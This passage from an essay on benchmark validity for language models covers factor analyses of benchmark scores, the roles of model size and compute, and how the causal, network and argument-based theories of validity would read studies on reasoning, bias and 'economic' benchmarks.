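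This is evidence against applying the human theory unchanged to language models. Freiesleben could reply that Ilić and Gignac had to use benchmarks that other people had written for other purposes, whereas he would have built one for each task in the network.

In September 2026, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reported a much broader check, using the answers of 53 models to 56 benchmarks. Seventeen benchmarks concerned capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and the rest concerned safety. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. They dropped four on which the best models barely differed from the typical one, and four whose scores depended too much on the format of the answer. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models.

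If reasoning and knowledge are distinct, two reasoning benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with a knowledge benchmark. Summarisation did appear distinct from the other capabilities. Among the rest, benchmarks for the same capability correlated no more strongly on average than benchmarks for different capabilities, with a difference of 0.00. The difference was about the same when Desai and colleagues analysed older and newer models separately.

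They also looked at individual answers on 37 of the benchmarks. In the statistical model they used, the probability that language model m gets item i right is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_m − b_i))

where θ_m is the language model's level on a latent trait and b_i is the difficulty of the item. For each pair of benchmarks, they either gave every language model a single θ or gave it a separate θ for each benchmark. They then compared how well the two versions predicted answers that they had held back. Their measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one.

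| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separate traits helped slightly less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. On the network account, this is a serious problem for how benchmark makers now use the word "reasoning", because if reasoning and knowledge have the same relations to everything else, the two words mean the same thing.

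The bottom row covers whether models decline harmful requests (refusal) and whether they wrongly decline harmless ones (over-refusal). Desai and colleagues regard these as clearly distinct, and models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. A single trait cannot represent benchmarks whose scores move in opposite directions, so part of the gain may come from one tendency, caution, that helps a model on refusal benchmarks and hurts it on over-refusal benchmarks.

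The result for reasoning has limits too. The group labelled "reasoning" included school mathematics, law school admission questions, everyday inference and matching records in databases, so its members may not belong together. For multiple-choice questions, Desai and colleagues initially allowed only five tokens, or short pieces of text, per answer. Most models therefore had no room to write out their steps, and their scores on a reasoning benchmark may depend more on recall. They also did not remove the influence of general ability before comparing the groups, which could raise all the correlations and hide smaller differences between reasoning and knowledge.

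### How the test was built, and what it measured

Two tests can agree because they measure the same construct or because they use the same method. In 1959 Campbell and Fiske proposed separating these influences by measuring each of several constructs with each of several methods. Desai and colleagues could do this only for parts of their collection. Among benchmarks for social bias, correlations between gender and race scores from the same benchmark were on average 0.72 higher than correlations between scores for the same type of bias from two different benchmarks. A developer who compared models on "gender bias" could therefore get very different rankings from different benchmarks.

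Desai and colleagues also report that for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the format of a benchmark predicted its correlations better than its concept did, especially when another language model judged the answers. This finding is harder to interpret because format and concept were almost the same variable in that comparison. All but one of the refusal benchmarks used a language model as judge, and none of the other benchmarks did.

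The method worked better on a single benchmark, BBQ, which is supposed to measure bias. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters outside research because BBQ accuracy was the only bias result among the benchmarks OpenAI reported for GPT-5.

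A causal theorist can accept this as evidence about what affects BBQ scores, but would want to follow it up with an experiment, such as rewriting the items to require less reasoning and seeing which models improved.

### Model size and the general factor

Model size might explain the correlations in these studies more simply than general ability does, because larger models tend to do better on almost everything. Kearns argues that researchers who use statistical models borrowed from psychology can mistake size for a capability. Kearns analysed 4,395 models from the public leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.64. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Parameter count accounted for about 47%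 of the variance in that factor.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, has two layers. Each capability depends partly on size, and each task score depends on the capabilities plus an error of its own:

capability_k = w_k log(n) + u_k

score_i = λ_i1 capability_1 + … + λ_i5 capability_5 + e_i

Here n is the number of parameters and u_k is the part of capability k that size does not explain. Kearns first transformed the scores, because performance tends to rise with size along an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of guessing. Three substantial factors then replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns connects one with simple counting and parsing, one with common sense and short chains of reasoning, and one with keeping track of changes over many steps.

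The results do not quite support Kearns's conclusion that the general factor was an illusion produced by size. An analysis of the transformed scores without information about size gave almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation seems to have split the dominant factor, not the inclusion of size. All three factors were also related to size, so a general factor could still stand above them, as *g* does in the human theory.

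Size and a general capability could also both help explain why scores on different tasks correlate. If larger models reason better because they are larger, a real reasoning ability should correlate with size. When Kearns removed the effect of size on each task, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so something other than the number of parameters, perhaps the amount or quality of training data, also makes the same models good at many tasks.

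Kearns then tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict performance on a task not used to estimate them. For each task, Kearns related the capabilities to the lowest 80% of scores and used the result to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for size alone. This is weak evidence that the new method predicts better than the existing one. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference between their average errors was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the improvement came from a single task, which involved working out when someone could have been somewhere.

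Kearns also disagrees with Freiesleben about where a network should come from. Kearns thinks that importing the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory distorts it, because language models differ from people in how they learn and in how much size matters. Kearns would rather build up capabilities from the models' own scores. This improves the fit, but someone still has to name the factors, and the names may lose their ordinary meaning. For example, a factor that Kearns connects with common sense is most strongly related to detecting sarcasm and recognising humorous changes to names. If a developer called it "reasoning", most customers would expect something else. Freiesleben's approach keeps the ordinary meaning but risks a poor fit.

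### What would explain a match

If researchers eventually find a network of relations that makes only true predictions about language models, a realist will still ask why those predictions are true. The same correlation between reasoning and working memory could arise because both depend on one attribute, because larger models are better at both, or because companies that pay for good reasoning data also pay for training on long documents.

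The explanations predict different results when a developer changes a model. Suppose that the two scores correlate 0.7 across sixty models and have the same standard deviation. One would expect, from the correlation alone, that a model scoring 15 points higher on reasoning would score 10.5 points higher on working memory. A developer then trains a model on reasoning problems and raises its reasoning score by 15 points. If the correlation came only from company budgets, the model's working memory score may not improve at all. If the training strengthened something that both capabilities depend on, the working memory score should rise too.

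Freiesleben answers the realist that if there are real causes behind the scores, they should produce systematic correlations, so a good match with them is at least necessary for the network to be right. This is mostly true, though two causes can cancel out and leave no correlation. If there are no such causes, he thinks a match still partly justifies describing language models in the vocabulary of human psychology.

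Defenders of networks could also include laws about what training does, since Cronbach and Meehl had laws in mind and not just tables of correlations. Such a network would predict that certain kinds of practice improve both reasoning and working memory, and developers could test the prediction by training one copy of a model and leaving another alone. The network would contain many of the causal claims that Borsboom wants, but not the claim that "reasoning" names one of the causes.

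A network of this kind may be enough for a firm that only wants to know how a model will perform. A realist would still object that it describes the effects of training without explaining them, so nobody could tell in advance whether those effects would carry over to a model built in a new way.

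## What a benchmark would have to show

On the causal theory, a benchmark can be valid even if its makers have shown nothing about it. Makers who want to claim that it measures reasoning still need evidence. Borsboom did not write a checklist for benchmarks, but his theory implies roughly five demands, which are easiest to meet in this order:

1. Name the attribute, and say what would count as a model having more of it.
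2. Give grounds for thinking that it is one attribute.
3. Describe how the attribute produces right answers.
4. Rule out the main rival causes of the scores.
5. State a result that would refute the claim.

Few benchmark makers do all of this. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 reviewers read 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Its percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 articles that had two reviewers.

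### Naming one attribute

Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the articles gave a widely accepted definition.

Benchmark makers can still use a contested word if they choose one meaning for it. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes Wallach and colleagues' distinction between a background concept, everything that different people mean by a term, and a systematised concept, the one definition that a benchmark is built for. For example, an engineer who asks about "mathematical ability" may want to know how accurate a model will be in some application, while a cognitive scientist may want to know how the model resembles people.

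The causal theory requires differences in the attribute to cause differences in scores, so the definition also has to cover what makes one model have more of the attribute than another, without mentioning the benchmark score. For example, a benchmark's makers could say that model A reasons better than model B if A can draw correct conclusions from longer chains of unfamiliar premises. They could then be wrong about whether the better reasoner scores higher on the benchmark.

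In 61.2% of the articles, the authors treated what they were measuring as a composite, such as "agentic capabilities", which included recognising what a user wants and producing output in a fixed structure. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such parts separately. The causal theory almost requires this, because a total over separate parts is only an index, and a benchmark could measure only the parts. Another 36.5% treated the phenomenon as a single whole, and their authors would need some reason to think it is one.

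### From the attribute to the answer

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shows what an account of the response process might include. Its makers presented it as a way to probe informal reasoning and attributed its difficulty to reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic, so the makers gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every problem requires. If the benchmark mainly measures reasoning, models should fail most often on the problems that require the most reasoning, not on those with the longest texts or the largest numbers.

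Benchmark makers can investigate rival causes with experiments like those described earlier, such as rewriting questions and moving the right answer. They often have reason to, because 42.6% of the articles reused material from existing benchmarks and 38.2% used human exams or other existing sources, and models may have been trained on this material. Exams can also be unrepresentative in less obvious ways. AIME, a mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on it may still fail when the numbers are large.

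An AI agent can sometimes pass benchmark tasks with no ability at all. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents. On one of them, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Any maker of such a benchmark could easily test a do-nothing agent on it before release.

About half of the articles (53.4%) presented some evidence of validity. The reviewers set a low bar and counted even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% included a comparison with other benchmarks for similar phenomena, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

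Evidence for a theory is stronger when the result could have contradicted it. Sühr and colleagues cite Paul Meehl, who wrote that good theories should face "grave danger" from researchers' tests. Their example of a test without danger concerns saliency maps, pictures meant to show which parts of an image a neural network relied on. Early users thought the maps looked plausible, but networks with random weights produced similar maps. The prediction that models that do well on other benchmarks will also do well on a new one is similarly weak, because it would come true for almost any hard set of questions. The prediction that training a model to reason about law will also improve its planning is a stronger test because it could easily turn out to be false.

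### Two worlds with the same correlations

Suppose four benchmarks, on number sequences, syllogisms, planning and law, are all presented as measures of reasoning. Across a large population of language models, scores on every pair of benchmarks correlate at 0.64, the average Kearns found between tasks on a public leaderboard. Scores are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

In the first world, language models differ in a single reasoning ability ξ, which affects all four scores:

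X_i = 0.8 ξ + e_i

In the second world, there is no such ability. Each benchmark measures a separate skill without error, and models with a larger training budget B have more of every skill:

X_i = S_i = 0.8 B + u_i

Here u_i is the part of skill i that doesn't depend on the size of the budget. It might reflect how much of the budget the developer spent on that kind of material. The residuals e_i and u_i all have a variance of 0.36 and are unrelated to each other.

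In both worlds, the correlation between any two benchmarks is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the one-factor model fits perfectly, with four loadings of 0.8. In the second world the latent variable is the training budget, because scores on different benchmarks are unrelated among models with equal budgets. If all the variables are normally distributed, the two worlds produce the same distribution of scores, so testing more models would not tell them apart.

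Changing a model can help distinguish a general reasoning ability from a separate skill. Suppose a developer copies a model and trains the copy on sequences, using a negligible fraction of the original training budget, until its sequence score rises by 0.8. If the training improved a general reasoning ability, ξ must have risen by 1, and the other three scores should rise too. If it improved a separate skill, the other scores should not change.

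| Basis for the prediction | Sequences | Syllogisms | Planning | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reasoning ability improved | +0.80 | +0.80 | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| One of four separate skills improved | +0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlations between models | +0.80 | +0.51 | +0.51 | +0.51 |

The last row shows how much higher an untouched model is expected to score on the other benchmarks than one whose sequence score is 0.8 lower. Using this difference to predict the effect of training gives the wrong answer in both worlds.

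VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, prove a general version of this. If a treatment can affect the scores only through one latent variable, it must change them in proportion to their loadings:

Δ_i / λ_i = Δ_j / λ_j

Here Δ_i is the average change in score i. For the earlier benchmarks with loadings of 8, 6, 5 and 4, training that adds 4 points to the first should add 3, 2.5 and 2 points to the others.

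The rule also applies to differences between groups, so researchers can sometimes use it without running an experiment. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied it to a life-satisfaction questionnaire and data on which respondents later died. The associations between individual answers and mortality did not follow the loadings, which is strong evidence against a single underlying satisfaction that accounts for all these associations.

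A lopsided result can occur even in the first world, where a general reasoning ability exists, so it does not prove that we are in the second. A developer could raise the sequence score by teaching the model the format of sequence questions, which would change e_1 but leave ξ and the other scores the same. A result in proportion to the loadings can mislead too, because a larger training budget raises all four scores equally in the second world. The most informative experiment would keep the budget nearly fixed and teach a benchmark's subject without its format. If training separately on sequences, planning and law never raised scores on the other benchmarks, the case for a general ability would be weak.

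In the second world, each of the four benchmarks measures its own skill. On the causal theory, none of them measures reasoning, because models there do not differ in any general reasoning ability that could cause their scores to differ. By Borsboom's definition, the four are also valid for training budget, since differences in budget cause differences in all the scores. The average of the four would be a good measure of budget, because budget accounts for 88% of the average's variance, the same share that reasoning accounts for in the first world.

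One could still call the four skills together "reasoning", but the average would then be an index and not a measurement.

### Compute as the shared cause

Sühr and colleagues suggest that something like the second world may be real. Benchmarks that claim to measure intelligence correlate with each other, but they point out that this may just reflect pre-training compute, the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training. That compute depends on the model's size and the amount of training data. A new benchmark's correlation with older ones is then hard to interpret, because if the older ones never measured intelligence, correlating with them counts against the new one.

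One could avoid the problem by defining machine intelligence as pre-training compute. Sühr and colleagues think this definition would mislead people, who expect "intelligence" to mean roughly what it means for humans. It would also make "the model became more intelligent because it had more compute" true by definition.

A shared factor can look even stronger when researchers remove differences in preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the equal-practice method described earlier to 61 fairly small models and 24 benchmarks. Average agreement between benchmark rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. A single component then accounted for 86% of the variance in scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one latent factor dominates what they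 call model potential.

That factor could be a general ability, but the same thing would happen in the second world. Equal practice removes much of the difference in how developers spent their budgets, but not in how large the budgets were. If it reduced the variance of u_i from 0.36 to 0.10, the correlations between benchmarks would rise from 0.64 to 0.86 without any general ability appearing.

Comparing models with equal budgets would be more revealing. The correlations between their benchmark scores would disappear in the second world, but in the first they would still be about 0.39 if budget and reasoning correlate at 0.8. Kearns's adjustment for model size does not settle the matter, because size is an incomplete measure of compute.

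*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* describes a related approach, which looks for capabilities after controlling for the base model a group of models descends from. This removes the effect of the compute they share, but also the effect of any reasoning ability they all inherited, so it can only reveal capabilities that changed after the base model was finished.

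### Four economic benchmarks on one leaderboard

Developers of the leading models mostly do not publish parameter counts, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release date in a similar way. Zhu wanted to know whether "economic" benchmarks, which are meant to represent paid professional work and multi-step tasks with software tools, measure anything distinct from general test performance.

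The scores come from a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as of 6 July 2026. Four of the twelve benchmarks were economic: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (work at a computer's command line), τ³-Banking (banking procedures) and τ²-Bench (tool use). The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction following. The main results use the 96 model configurations, out of 421, that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one reasoning or effort setting, so some models appear more than once. Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before collecting the data.

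The structural hypotheses concerned how many factors the scores contain and what those factors represent. The twelve benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, well above the 50% threshold. Release date accounted for about half of the variance in this factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark reduced the factor's share to 59.6%. That drop of 14.9 points just missed the threshold of 15, and its 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so the true size of the drop is very uncertain.

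Even after this adjustment, Zhu's chosen rule for counting factors supported only one, so the economic benchmarks did not form their own factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. So did a test of factual knowledge and another set of command-line tasks that Zhu had classed as scientific coding.

The predictive hypothesis was that several factors would forecast economic scores better than one overall index. Zhu left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. The average explained 77.1% of the variance in the economic scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. With each benchmark's variance scaled to 1, using the factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Predictions clearly improved for three of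 the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

This support for several factors depends on the prediction method, which the plan had not specified. The improvement appeared with two linear methods, but the plain average did better on all four benchmarks with two methods based on decision trees, which predicted less accurately overall.

The structural and predictive tests that Zhu presents as disagreeing can both be correct, because they concern different claims. Using three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so the gain suggests that the leaderboard as a whole contains more than one useful dimension, but does not show that economic work is one of them. With only 96 configurations, a second dimension could be too weak for the factor-counting rule to detect and still improve predictions slightly. Zhu did not try predicting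 the four economic benchmarks with all of them left out at once, which would have been a better test of whether they add anything to the academic ones.

The strong correlations do not show that there is one general capability either. Zhu notes that they are consistent with either a single capability or several that improve together over time. These two possibilities correspond to the two worlds of the numerical example, with time in place of the training budget.

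### What each account would conclude

The three accounts of validity would draw different conclusions from these results:

| Account | What the results support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Some shared cause, or several that change together, affects most of the scores | Experiments showing whether a capability is among the causes |
| Argument-based | The leaderboard average is a good guide to scores on the economic benchmarks | Results from real professional work |
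| Network | The benchmarks are related, but "economic" does not mark out a distinct capability | A theory, stated in advance, of how economic capability relates to the others |

None of these theorists would accept that the leaderboard measures a distinct economic capability. A network theorist would object mainly that the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other, which is poor discriminant evidence. Freiesleben would probably suspect the benchmarks before giving up the concept. A follower of Kane would first ask how the scores will be used. A firm can use the average of the other benchmarks to guess a model's τ³-Banking score before anyone has run the test, but a bank cannot rely on the same evidence to hand over its customer accounts, because every result in the study comes from the leaderboard.

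Zhu proposes that a new benchmark "adds a construct" if it separates from the general factor and is also easier to predict from several factors than from one average. The disagreement would be sharper if the economic benchmarks had passed this test. A network theorist could then accept that they added a construct, provided that a theory had predicted the pattern. Borsboom could not, because developers may have started buying training material for office work, banking and command-line tasks at about the same time. Separate skills would then have improved together and formed their own factor, and no general economic capability would be needed to explain it. To check for such a capability, a developer could train one copy of a model on banking procedures and see whether its command-line work also improved. The result would matter mainly to people who plan to change the models.

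### Rankings and forecasts

The five demands are too strict for many ordinary uses of benchmarks. Sühr and colleagues object to calling benchmarks measures of intelligence, but still accept them as a way to rank models and encourage competition. They cite work in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image recognition benchmarks. The accuracy of individual models changed a good deal, but their order stayed much the same. A researcher choosing between two training methods may need only the order. Such rankings are reliable only for models trained on the same data, and competing language models rarely are.

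Borsboom separates measurement from prediction, so on his account forecasting doesn't require a single attribute either. If a firm needs a model to write database queries, a benchmark can consist of a fair sample of such queries, with a check that each one returns the right data. It doesn't matter to the firm whether the model succeeds through one ability or twenty. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks of this kind, so most makers who want to forecast success at work need evidence that their artificial tasks predict performance on real ones, which is a different problem from the one Borsboom raises.

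A benchmark can support a modest claim without supporting a stronger one. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics problems, but ask for more clarity when people go on to discuss logical reasoning. GSM8K's makers need not meet the five demands to say how well a model solves such problems, but they would have to meet them to say that the scores measure a reasoning ability the model also uses elsewhere.

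Even when makers claim that a benchmark measures something, it would be unreasonable to expect it to meet every demand before release. Researchers often describe the response process only later, as they did with thermometers, and nobody can rule out rival causes that nobody has thought of. Bean and colleagues do not expect every benchmark to satisfy all of their own checklist, but they ask makers to explain what they skipped. Makers who have defined reasoning and said what result would refute their claim have at least given other researchers a hypothesis to test. There is less excuse for skipping these two steps, because they take little work.

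A forecast that rests only on correlations can stop working when developers change how they train models. In the second world, the sequence benchmark predicts legal skill with a correlation of 0.64. Suppose developers then start training models for that benchmark, which raises scores by amounts that vary between models with a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to anything else. The correlation with legal skill falls to 0.45. A firm that uses the benchmark to choose a legal assistant would notice the drop if it regularly compared scores with the quality of the work, and it could switch to a better predictor without knowing why the old one had failed.
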